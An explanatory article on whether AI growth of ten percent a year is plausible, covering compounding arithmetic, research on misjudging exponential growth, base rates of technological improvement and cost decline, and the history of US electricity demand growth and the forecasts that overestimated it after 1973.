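# Ten percent a year: whether AI capability and adoption can grow at that rate, and how long past technologies have sustained it

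## What ten percent a year means and why it adds up

A quantity that grows by ten percent a year increases each year by a tenth of its latest total, not its original one. This is compound growth. Savings accounts, populations and young industries have all grown this way for varying lengths of time. A forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will grow by ten percent a year applies the same arithmetic to a field that has no single quantity to measure.

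"AI growth" may refer to computing power, which has lately multiplied from year to year, so ten percent would be close to a standstill. It may also refer to the efficiency of training methods, measured by how much less computation a developer needs each year to build an equally good model. Some people mean test scores, where a percentage can be hard to interpret because the points on a test have no fixed size. Others count users, but if 95% of a population already uses AI, that share can't grow by ten percent. Nobody can check a growth forecast without a unit. Even with one, arithmetic alone doesn't settle how long the growth can last, and the only evidence on that is the record of earlier technologies.

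### The arithmetic

The formula for compound growth is

final = start × (1 + r)^n

where r is the yearly growth rate as a decimal (0.10 for ten percent) and n is the number of years. Starting from 100 units, the first year adds 10, the second 11, the third 12.1. After ten years the total is 259, or 2.59 times the start. Adding a flat 10 units every year would give only 200. The other 59 units are growth on earlier growth, and multiplying out the formula separates them into layers: growth on the ten basic increases comes to 45 units, growth on that growth to 12, and all the later layers together to a little over 2.

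Over a decade, compounding produces noticeably more growth than adding the same amount each year, and over longer spans it accounts for most of the growth. A quantity that grows ten percent a year reaches 6.7 times its starting value after 20 years and 17.4 times after 30. Adding ten percent of the starting value each year would give 3 times and 4 times.

The doubling time is often easier to picture than the rate. A quantity growing at a yearly rate r doubles in n years when (1 + r)^n = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), which is 7.3 years at ten percent. The doubling time doesn't depend on the starting amount, so growing from 1,000 to 2,000 takes as long as growing from 1 to 2.

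| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.63 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.59 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29 |
| 2.5-fold (150%) | 9 months | about 9,500 |
| 5-fold (400%) | 5 months | about 9.8 million |

Doubling the annual rate more than doubles the ten-year gain. Going from 5% to 10% raises the gain from 63% to 159%, and going from 20% to 40% raises it from about 520% to about 2,800%. People use the word "growth" for every row, though the changes in the last two rows are much larger than those in the first two.

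The rule of 72 estimates doubling time without logarithms, by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. At ten percent a year it gives 7.2 years, very close to the exact figure. The rule is inaccurate at high rates. For 2.5-fold annual growth, it gives just under six months, but the true answer is nine months.

Small errors in the rate also compound. Forecasts of 8% and 12% a year are each two points off ten percent. After a decade, the first gives 2.16 times the starting quantity and the second gives 3.11 times, which is 44% more. After thirty years, they give about 10 times and 30 times.

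The average annual growth rate over a past period is r = (final / start)^(1/n) − 1, where n is the number of years. Something that tripled in ten years grew by an average of 11.6% a year. Dividing the 200% gain by ten gives 20%, which is too high because it ignores compounding. The formula uses only the first and last values, so an average rate is weak evidence that growth was steady. For example, growth of 21% one year and none the next also averages ten percent a year.

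### Points, stocks and ceilings

Much confusion about growth rates comes from quantities that are themselves percentages. If the share of firms using some tool rises from 20% to 22%, it has risen by two percentage points and grown by ten percent, since two is a tenth of twenty. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different forecasts. Starting from 20%, the share would take 40 years to reach 100% at two points a year, but only 17 at ten percent a year. Growth of ten percent a year can't continue indefinitely, because a share can't exceed 100%. A share of 80% would grow to 88%, then 96.8%, and would pass 100% in the third year.

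A second trap is confusing a stock, the total in existence, with a flow, the amount added in a given period. Suppose a company owns 1,000 servers, buys 100 more every year and scraps none. Its purchases, the flow, do not grow. Its stock of servers grows by 10% in the first year, 9.1% in the second and 5.3% in the tenth, because 100 machines are a smaller share of the total each year. If purchases instead double every year, to 200 and then 400, the stock grows by 18% in the second year and 31% in the third. A headline about that second year could truthfully report growth of 100% in purchases or 18% in the stock. For the stock to keep growing at ten percent, purchases have to rise too, from 100 to 110 to 121, which is one reason steady growth in a total becomes harder to pay for as the total gets larger.

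Then there is the ceiling. Growth at a constant percentage is exponential and has no upper limit on paper, whereas most real quantities have one. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the standard examples of exponential growth play out against a limited carrying capacity, the largest amount that the surroundings can support, and that a logistic model may therefore suit the long run better. The logistic formula describes an S-curve:

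N(t) = K / (1 + A × e^(−kt))

Here N(t) is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, k is the growth rate the process would have with unlimited room, e is the constant 2.718, and A fixes the starting point: it equals (K − N₀) / N₀, where N₀ is the initial quantity. Differentiating the formula and dividing by N gives the percentage growth at any moment:

percentage growth = k × (1 − N/K)

The term in brackets is the fraction of room left below the ceiling, and percentage growth falls in proportion to it. Suppose that k is ten percent and the ceiling is everyone. The number of users then grows at 9.8% a year when 2% of people use the technology, 5% when half do, and 1% when 90% do. Percentage growth falls from the start, but the percentage points added per year rise from 0.2 at 2% adoption to 2.5 at 50%, then fall to 0.9 at 90%. In the first half of the curve, an observer who counts points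 will therefore report a speed-up and one who computes percentages will report a slowdown, and both will be correct.

It is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. With the same k, growth when 2% of the population has adopted would be 9.8% a year if the ceiling were the whole population and 9.6% if it were half, a difference that survey error would hide.

### How people misjudge compounding

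People who hear a growth rate rarely calculate how it compounds, and their guesses are usually too low. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) calls this exponential growth bias and defines it as a tendency to linearize exponential functions, or treat the curve as a straight line.

In a 2011 experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 undergraduates in San Diego how much money a saver would have after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. In one version, the saver put aside $400 a month at 10% yearly interest. Some students had to guess, while others had a calculator and scratch paper and were told to use them. In both groups, the median estimate rose in a straight line over the years. Among the students with calculators, the median for 40 years was $211,200, which is $2.2 million too low. Most of them reached that figure by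 adding up all the deposits and then adding ten percent once. Yet all of them believed they would have done worse without the calculators.

This task is harder than plain compounding because new money is added every month. But McKenzie and Liersch also describe an earlier study by Eisenstein and Hoch, which asked about a single deposit of $1,000 left for 24 years at 9%. Most people in that study also answered too low, and many of their answers fit straight-line growth.

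Psychologists had measured this error long before. In experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. A typical series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year and, at that rate, reaches 22,026 five years later. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* summarizes the 1975 results in a formula. When the true yearly factor is e^b, people extrapolate with α × e^(βb), where α reflects a general readiness to name large numbers and β is the fraction of the exponent they take into account. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person would continue the series to roughly 400 instead of 22,026. Because this series nearly triples every year, the same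 fraction may not apply to growth of ten percent.

Researchers disagree about why people misjudge compound growth. In the 1975 model, people multiply, as they should, but by too small a factor. The students in San Diego seem not to have compounded at all. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, allow for both, with a formula that mixes the exponential and straight-line answers in a proportion that varies from person to person. Someone halfway between the two would expect a quantity growing ten percent a year to reach 10.7 times its starting value after 30 years, when the correct figure is 17.4 times. About a third of their sample ignored compounding entirely.

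Stango and Zinman looked for the bias outside the laboratory, in household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Interviewers had asked people what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The right answer is 35%, because the borrower pays the debt down each month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Of those who answered, 98% gave too low a rate. Households with a larger error borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics. McKenzie and Liersch reasonably doubt that the question isolates compounding, since a person can understand exponential growth and still forget that the debt shrinks. The survey is better evidence that such errors go together with worse finances than of what causes them.

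People underestimate growth less when they are given a doubling time instead of a percentage. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people how many infections a country with 974 would have after 30 days. Nearly all were students at Swiss universities, and none were in the sciences or engineering. One group read that infections grew by 9% a day, the other that they doubled every 8 days, which is practically the same speed. The correct answer is about 13,000. The median guess was 5,000 in the first group and 15,000 in the second, and the share of people who guessed too low fell from 65% to 41%. At a faster pace, 26% a day or a doubling every 3 days, the correct answer is about a million. The median guesses were 15,000 and 256,000, so the doubling time helped again, but most people were still far off.

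The students did worst when they had to compare two rates. They were asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The median answer was 8,600 in the group given percentages and 82,000 in the group given doubling times. The correct answer is about 985,000. Comparing a forecast of 8% a year with one of 12% is a milder form of the same problem.

Knowing about the bias does little to protect people from it. In the same study, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that most other participants had guessed too low. A calculator also does not help much if someone has the wrong idea of the process. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019) also concludes this, from an experiment in which participants strongly overrated their own accuracy.

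Concrete instruction works better. Participants whom Eisenstein and Hoch taught the rule of 72 made smaller errors. The rule estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 72 by the interest rate. At 9%, money doubles about every 8 years, so $1,000 becomes about $8,000 in 24 years, close to the exact $7,911. The rule does not work for monthly deposits. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told a random part of their American sample that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that cases were doubling every three days. Those few sentences changed how participants estimated the growth, mainly its curvature.

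Inverting a series can also help. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 Utrecht students falling series instead of rising ones, which is like reporting land per person instead of population. The median student now took account of between 54% and 65% of the exponent, and the best quarter extrapolated correctly. Extra data made predictions worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers found that 128 Leiden students' predictions were about a third as high when seven numbers, rather than three, covered the same stretch of growth. They attribute this to people going by the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as the values move closer together.

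The most useful change to a graph of growth is to give it a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend the trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately and underestimated exponential ones, but less so on a logarithmic scale. Constant percentage growth is a straight line on that scale. An S-curve flattens on it from the beginning, while on an ordinary axis the same curve keeps getting steeper until it is halfway to its ceiling.

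## How common ten percent a year is across hundreds of technologies

Ten percent a year is a middling rate for improvements in technical performance, a fast one for falling costs and an ordinary one for growth in production volumes. These comparisons come from surveys of many technologies at once, which give a fairer idea of how common the rate is than the best-documented cases do. Those cases, such as the computer chip, are well documented partly because their growth was unusual.

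### Estimates from patents

Measuring how fast a technology improves requires performance figures that span many years, and for most technologies nobody has kept them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had measured about 30 fields, but the patents in those fields make up less than 15% of the US patent system, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate the rates for nearly all other technologies.

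The researchers first sorted the patents into 1,757 domains, each a set of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific knowledge. Mailing a CD and sending a song over the internet both deliver music, but they belong to different domains because one moves an object and the other moves a signal. To find the patents that best represent each domain, they looked for overlaps between the US and international classification systems.

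Next they measured how central the patents in each domain were. Patents cite earlier patents, so the citations link inventions into a network. A patent is central if many of the paths from older inventions to newer ones pass through it. A domain with many central patents is on the main routes by which ideas spread, which is a reason to expect it to improve quickly. The researchers fitted a curve relating average centrality to the measured rate of improvement in the 30 domains that had one, then used it to estimate a rate for every domain.

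The estimates run from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 82.7% by less than 25%. A few very fast domains raise the mean to 19.19%, well above the typical rate. The paper gives no figure for ten percent, but if the slower 60% were spread evenly between 1.9% and 12.5%, about 46% of all domains would improve by less than ten percent a year, so ten percent is probably close to the median.

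The highest and lowest estimates deserve less trust than those in the middle. MIT News reports that estimates in the later journal version range from 2% a year for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a type of information-exchange system. Nobody had measured a domain improving anywhere near that fast, so the highest estimates extrapolate far beyond the cases used to fit the curve. The domains estimated to improve faster than computer chips are mostly software and algorithms. Singh told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so these estimates are especially hard to check.

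### Measured performance

Direct measurements give a narrower spread. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) found rates between 3.1% and 65% a year. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) describes each domain's rate as roughly constant over time, though rates differ widely between domains. If so, a domain's past rate is a reasonable first guess at its future rate.

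Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, define these yearly rates as the slope of the natural logarithm of performance plotted against time. A slope of 0.10 is compound growth of 10.5% a year, so the definition makes little difference near ten percent. It makes a large difference for the fastest technologies, where a slope of 0.65 means that performance grows by 92% a year.

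The number of patents in a technology is a poor guide to how fast it improves. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) quotes figures in which electrical information transmission, with 44,910 patents, improves by 14.3% a year, while genome sequencing, with 3,990, improves by 29.3%.

Basnet and Magee offer an explanation for why some technologies improve ten or twenty times as fast as others. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas, and each success adds to the stock available for the next combination, so every domain improves exponentially. Two factors make the rates differ. The first is how much a change to one component disturbs the rest. Engineers can divide a computer chip, which handles information, into fairly independent parts. Machines that carry power are harder to divide, and side effects such as waste heat or corroding battery electrodes can take up a large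 share of the design work. The second factor is scaling, or how much performance changes when a designer changes a dimension. Doubling the size of a blast furnace, for example, reduces its cost by about 40%. The model fits what engineers know about these technologies, but Basnet and Magee call for independent tests of its predictions.

### Costs and production volumes

Cost per unit is easier to compare across technologies than performance. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from milk and polystyrene to transistors. Ten percent a year is fast among them. The median cost fell by about 6% a year, and only around one technology in five had declines of roughly ten percent or more. Costs fell much faster for transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing than for the rest, at 30% to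 57% a year. Most of the technologies near ten percent were plastics and synthetic fibres, but solar panels were also in that group. Thirteen of the 66 showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, maize and refined sugar. The cost of nuclear electricity rose.

DNA sequencing shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its cost fell 57% a year, so a dollar bought more than twice as much sequencing each year as the year before, while the patent researchers estimated that genome sequencing improved 29.3% a year. The two figures use different measures and may not cover the same years. Neither is wrong, but a forecaster who used one as the base rate for the other would soon be off by a large factor.

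Cost data can also understate improvement because they leave out changes in quality. A television set today does far more than an early one, but the price per set doesn't reflect this. Cleaner or safer power stations cost more to build, which looks like a lack of progress if cost is the only measure.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) lists production growth for 51 products and technologies, most of them also in the earlier collection. Median growth was about 12% a year, and more than half grew by at least ten percent a year. Costs did not fall at the same rate as production grew. Wind turbine production, for example, grew by about 40% a year, while the cost of turbines fell by less than 4% a year.

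The output of a new product commonly grows by ten percent a year for a decade or two. However, most of the series cover less than 20 years, and in some of them growth varied widely from year to year. Production of primary magnesium grew by an average of about 14% a year over 39 years, but growth in any one year typically differed from that average by several times 14 percentage points.

### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

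A base rate tells a forecaster where to start. How wrong the forecast might be after ten years depends on how shocks behave, and Farmer and Lafond built a simple model of this. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a materials shortage that raises the cost one year also raises the forecast for later years. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats every departure from the line as temporary. That method understates the uncertainty of long-range forecasts because it doesn't let shocks accumulate.

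In the basic version, a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, has an error with variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term in the brackets is the accumulation of future shocks. The second exists because the forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it from the past, and an error in the yearly rate does more damage the longer the forecast runs. With only five past changes, that second term is already twice as large as the first at ten years. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tend to persist, so that a good year often follows a good year. Allowing for this roughly doubles the variance.

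Suppose a technology costs $100 and its cost has fallen by about ten percent a year for 33 years, with shocks as large as those Farmer and Lafond measured for solar panels. Their full formula gives a central forecast of $37 after ten years. There is about a two-thirds chance that the cost will be between $18 and $76, and a 95% chance that it will be between $9 and $158. There is about a one-in-twelve chance that it will not have fallen. If the forecast is based on only five past changes, the two-thirds range widens to between $13 and $107, even before allowing for doubt about the size of the shocks.

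These ranges are wide for a trend that has lasted a third of a century. Some technologies improve more steadily than solar panels, and several plastics with similar drift had shocks less than half as large. In general, though, technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond suggest that this may reflect a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

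They tested the model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened next (hindcasting). They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for the 53 technologies that had clearly improved, using six years of data at a time. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, up to the 16 yearly changes they could test properly, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. Beyond 11 years, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to test this, so the evidence is thin.

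AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) offers looser evidence about how trends end. In 11 long data series, it identifies 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress, which lasted between 5 and 78 years and averaged 20. AI Impacts picked these out by eye from a set of examples, so the 20-year average is not a reliable guide to how long progress in a technology will last. The series do show that a technology can improve for decades, stop for decades and then start again, which a single average rate would hide.

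### Time or experience

The random walk treats improvement as depending on time. It is a generalized form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. An older alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 while studying aircraft. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. People often explain this as learning by doing. If Wright's law is right, growth in AI or any other technology will continue only if production keeps expanding.

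Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws and four others on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. One of the four makes cost depend only on yearly output, as it would if all savings came from economies of scale. Another is Wright's law with a one-year delay. The last two combine total production with either time or yearly output. The researchers fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for every possible starting year.

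Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining time and total production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. The other formulas' ten-year forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the laws.

The near-tie has a mathematical explanation, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Write total production as x = A × e^(gt), growing at rate g, and cost as y = B × e^(−mt), falling at rate m. Eliminating t leaves

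y = constant × x^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law. So whenever production and cost both follow steady exponential trends, the two laws make the same predictions. Suppose that cost falls by ten percent a year and total production doubles every five years. One observer will report a ten percent fall per year, the other a 41% fall per doubling, and no amount of such data can tell them which is the cause. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

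Lafond and colleagues show why ups and downs in production rarely help to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's. Wright's law depends on the total ever produced, and one unusual year barely changes a large total. When production grows by ten percent a year, the fluctuations in the growth of the total are only about a fifth as large as those in yearly production. In their tests, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they had given it the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

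The two laws make different predictions when growth in production changes. In the example above, if total production began to double every two and a half years, Wright's law would predict a 19% annual fall in cost, while Moore's would still predict 10%. If yearly output instead levelled off, the next doubling of total production would take almost eight years and the one after that more than fifteen. Wright's law would then predict much slower progress, while Moore's would still predict 10% a year. The database contains too few cases of such changes to show which law is more accurate.

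Other evidence is mixed. Magee and colleagues found that costs kept falling exponentially even in domains where experience, which they measured by yearly patent output, did not grow exponentially. That counts against Wright's law if patents are a fair measure of experience. Causation may also run the other way, with lower costs raising production because cheaper products sell better. Either law works for a forecast that assumes output will keep growing at its old rate, but the choice matters a lot if the forecast assumes a boom or a halt in investment.

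### Acceleration and missing failures

Over very long periods, the percentage rate at which information technology improves seems to have risen, making its growth faster than exponential. The discussion so far has assumed a steady rate for each technology. If something grows by ten percent in the first year and the rate then rises by half a percentage point each year, it reaches 15.6 times its starting value after 20 years, compared with 6.7 times at a constant ten percent.

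Farmer and Lafond accept the evidence from earlier studies that improvement in computing has accelerated, and say that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years. Nagy and colleagues add that Moore's law may therefore do significantly worse than Wright's law over long horizons. There are signs of acceleration outside computing too. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) reports that improvement rates were nearly constant until the 1830s and then rose radically.

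This evidence gives little reason to raise a ten-year forecast. A long-run computing curve that joins mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and microchips can steepen because newer technologies improve faster than older ones, even if each improves at a constant rate. Within single technologies, the hindcasts up to 20 years ahead show no general speed-up, and at the longest horizons they suggest a slight slowdown.

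Selection bias is a more serious problem for estimating a base rate. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their database comes from published experience curves and is not a representative sample. Much of it covers chemicals and comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series end before the oil crises of that decade. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, so a product that failed after four years was excluded, however fast it had grown.

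Survivorship bias could greatly inflate the apparent success rate. In a hypothetical group of 100 new technologies that all start out growing by ten percent a year, 60 disappear within five years and leave no usable records, and 30 of the other 40 keep up the pace for a decade. A researcher working from the surviving records would find a success rate of 75%, but the true rate for a new technology would be 30%. Nobody knows the real proportions. The bias matters less for a technology that is already large and well established than for one that has just appeared.

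Patents solve only part of the problem. The patent record includes failures, because inventors file patents for products that never sell. But Singh and colleagues converted patent centrality into a rate of improvement using 30 domains that someone had thought worth measuring. If those domains improved faster than others with equally central patents, all 1,757 estimates are too high.

This kind of selection affects data on whole economies less, because statisticians record a country's output whether it does well or badly. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers used those records to ask whether China and India were likely to keep growing as fast as they had. They found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor predictor of its growth in the next. Periods in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year typically lasted about nine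 years, and growth then usually fell to around 2%, close to the world average. China's run of more than three decades was a rare exception. Technologies seem to hold their rates better than countries do, since longer records improved Farmer and Lafond's forecasts. But those tests included only technologies that had survived long enough to have a record, while the data on countries include unsuccessful ones.

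## Electricity in the United States: seventy years near ten percent

Electricity use in the United States grew by an average of 8.5% a year from 1902 to 1973, then by only 2% a year over the next decade. Growth near ten percent a year can therefore last about seventy years. But electricity was one of the most successful technologies of the century, so we can't infer from it how often growth lasts that long.

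The growth rates below come from the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a chapter in a 1986 study of electricity and the US economy. The third column compounds each rate over its period, and the fourth multiplies those results together.

| Period | Growth per year | Multiple over the period | Use at the end (1902 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902–1912 | 15.5% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1912–1920 | 10.8% | 2.3 | 9.6 |
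| 1920–1930 | 7.3% | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1930–1940 | 4.6% | 1.6 | 30 |
| 1940–1950 | 7.9% | 2.1 | 65 |
| 1950–1960 | 8.1% | 2.2 | 142 |
| 1960–1973 | 6.7% | 2.3 | 330 |
| 1973–1983 | 2.0% | 1.2 | 402 |

By 1973, electricity use was about 330 times what it had been in 1902, well short of the roughly 870 times that steady growth of ten percent a year would have produced. Growth was above ten percent only until 1920, while the industry was small. From 1912 to 1973 it averaged 7.4% a year, enough to double use in just under ten years.

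Two other sources give higher rates for the 1950s than the National Academies' 8.1% a year. Yearly totals in the federal Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) imply 9.0%, and *Demand Growth and the New Normal* (Faruqui and Shultz, 2012) gives 9.86%. Part of the gap is probably because the National Academies also counted electricity that factories generated for themselves, while the other two counted only sales.

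### What kept it growing

Growth came from one new use after another. In 1950 the average household customer used 1,845 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, about four-fifths of it for lighting, hot water, refrigeration and cooking. By 1960 the figure was 3,854 kWh. Over that decade the share of households with a television rose from 13% to 90%, and larger, frost-free refrigerators more than doubled the electricity used for refrigeration. Because most households already had a television by 1960, televisions could not add as much growth in the 1960s. Air conditioning and electric heating accounted for almost half of the next increase, to 7,066 kWh in 1970.

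The main source of growth also shifted between sectors. Industry, where electric motors had replaced steam power, used 59% of electricity in 1950, but growth in its use slowed from 8% a year in the 1950s to 4.7% between 1960 and 1973. About a fifth of industry's growth in the 1950s came from government plants that enriched uranium. From 1960 to 1973, electricity use grew fastest in shops and offices, at 9.5% a year, as they installed air conditioning and followed new standards for brighter lighting.

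Prices helped electricity use grow throughout. In the 40 years before 1973, the inflation-adjusted price of electricity fell steadily because larger power stations cost less per unit and burned their fuel more efficiently. Customers also switched to electricity from other forms of energy, whose use grew much more slowly in every period.

As a result, each dollar of economic growth came with a larger increase in electricity use. Between 1902 and 1912, each extra dollar of gross national product (GNP), in 1972 prices, came with an extra 0.29 kWh of electricity use. The figure rose to 0.58 kWh in the 1920s and 2.12 kWh after the Second World War. In the Great Depression, GNP fell by almost a third after 1929, but electricity use declined only slightly.

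### Why it slowed

The long run of growth ended with the Arab oil embargo of 1973. According to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004), electricity use fell from 1,713 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) that year to 1,706 in 1974. Researchers have attributed the slowdown to a larger base, a weaker economy, higher prices, better efficiency and saturation, meaning that most households already owned the main appliances. These explanations overlap, so their effects can't simply be added together, but the figures allow a rough test of each.

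Percentage growth falls as the base grows, even if the yearly additions stay the same. The next table shows this with EIA totals. *Managed Versus Unmanaged 7-Year Electric Growth* (Mills and Rosenfeld, 1987) is the source for the 1980 figure, and the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025) is the source for the 2024 figure.

| Period | Use at the start (TWh) | Added per year (TWh) | Growth per year |
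|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 291 | 40 | 9.0% |
| 1960–1970 | 688 | 70 | 7.3% |
| 1970–1980 | 1,392 | 70 | 4.2% |
| 2024–2025 | 4,098 | about 100 | about 2.5% |

The country added as much electricity use in the 1970s as in the 1960s, but from a base twice as large, so the growth rate fell by almost half. The 100 TWh added in 2025 was more than the yearly average in any of the three earlier decades. The same addition in 1950 would have meant growth of 34%. In *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, Ritchie finds the same pattern in electricity generation, which typically grew by close to 100 TWh a year from the 1970s to the 1990s while percentage growth kept falling.

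The size of the base doesn't explain the sudden slowdown, though. Between 1970 and 1973, electricity use rose by 107 TWh a year. If it had kept rising by that amount, growth would have averaged about 5% a year over the next decade. Instead, the increase fell to 44 TWh a year.

The National Academies concluded that slower economic growth was by far the most important cause of the slowdown in electricity growth. GNP grew by 4.17% a year from 1960 to 1973 and by 2.04% from 1973 to 1983, while electricity growth fell from 6.70% to 1.99%. In the earlier period, electricity use had grown 1.6 times as fast as GNP. If that ratio had held, the weaker economy alone would have cut electricity growth to 3.3%, accounting for almost three-quarters of the fall.

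However, the ratio was already declining, from 2.3 in 1947–1960, so assuming that it would have stayed at 1.6 is generous. Simple subtraction gives the economy a smaller role. GNP growth fell by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the 4.7-point fall in electricity growth. The other 55% came from electricity use per dollar of GNP, which had been rising by about 2.5% a year and stopped rising. The economy was certainly a major cause, but whether it was "by far the most important" depends on the method of calculation.

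Higher prices probably explain less. The National Academies cite a 1984 analysis by W. W. Hogan, who attributed only about 30% of the drop in demand to electricity prices. A rough check on households gives a similar result. The consumer price of electricity rose 18% after inflation between 1973 and 1983. In a 1981 review of the research, D. R. Bohi estimated that a 10% price rise eventually reduces household use by about 7%. At that rate, the 18% rise would have cut household use by about 11%, or 1.1 points a year over a decade. Growth in use per household customer fell by much more, nearly four points, from 6.2% a year in the 1960s to 2.5% in the 1970s. Meanwhile, fuel oil and natural gas more than doubled in price, which gave customers a reason to switch to electricity.

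Mills and Rosenfeld emphasized efficiency most, because saving electricity cost only a third to a fifth as much as supplying it from new power plants. They compared California, which had mandatory efficiency standards for buildings and appliances, with Texas, which had almost none. From 1977 to 1984, electricity use grew by 1.4% a year in California and 4.5% in Texas. Population growth accounts for only 0.8 percentage points of that gap.

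The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Mills and Rosenfeld acknowledge that California and Texas differ in climate, construction and industry, and that they can't tell how much of the gap came from regulation. Standards for homes and refrigerators can't explain why industrial electricity use per dollar of value added fell by 3% a year in California and rose by 2% in Texas.

Efficiency and saturation explain the slower growth of later decades better than they explain the break in 1973. Savings from efficient appliances build up slowly, as people replace old machines. EIA noted in 2013 that a new refrigerator used less than a third as much electricity as one from the late 1970s, although it was larger. Households also still had appliances left to buy when growth collapsed. In the early 1980s, only 27% of homes had central air conditioning, but builders were putting it in about two-thirds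 of new single-family houses.

### The forecasts that failed

In the early 1970s, planners expected electricity use to keep doubling every decade. At that rate, use would have risen from its 1973 level to about 3,430 TWh in 1983, but it reached only 2,151 TWh. Mills and Rosenfeld estimate that a large (1,000-megawatt) plant sells about 5 TWh a year, so the difference equals the output of roughly 255 such plants. Much of the planned construction never happened, but Mills and Rosenfeld write that planners and regulators still approved "far too many power plants", which customers then had to pay for.

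The slowdown was hard to recognize at first. Use grew by 6.2% in 1976 and 5.0% in 1977, so the stall of 1974 could have passed for a brief interruption. In 1977 utilities forecast growth of 5.7% a year for the next ten years. They lowered that forecast every year until 1985, as surveys by the industry's reliability council show in NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory:

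| Year of forecast | Growth expected over the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% a year |
| 1979 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 3.4% |
| 1983 | 2.8% |
| 1985 | 2.2% |
| 1988 | 2.0% |

Electricity use grew 2.3% a year from 1977 to 1984, so the forecasters took eight years to lower their forecasts to the rate at which use was already growing. If use had grown 5.7% a year, it would have been 26% higher in 1984.

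NREL gives several reasons for the error. A recession reduced the number of new homes and held back business expansion. The conservation measures that began after the oil crisis continued through the 1980s, and new efficiency standards reinforced them. More factories generated their own power. Utilities had also begun paying customers to save electricity.

Overestimating demand was expensive because utilities had to commit to coal or nuclear plants years before they knew whether customers would need the power. Inflation and delays raised construction costs further, and the average cost of electricity rose in many areas as the new plants opened. Higher prices discouraged use, so overbuilding may have slowed the growth it was meant to serve. Utilities also had reason to fear forecasting too little demand, since they could not build new plants quickly to relieve a shortage.

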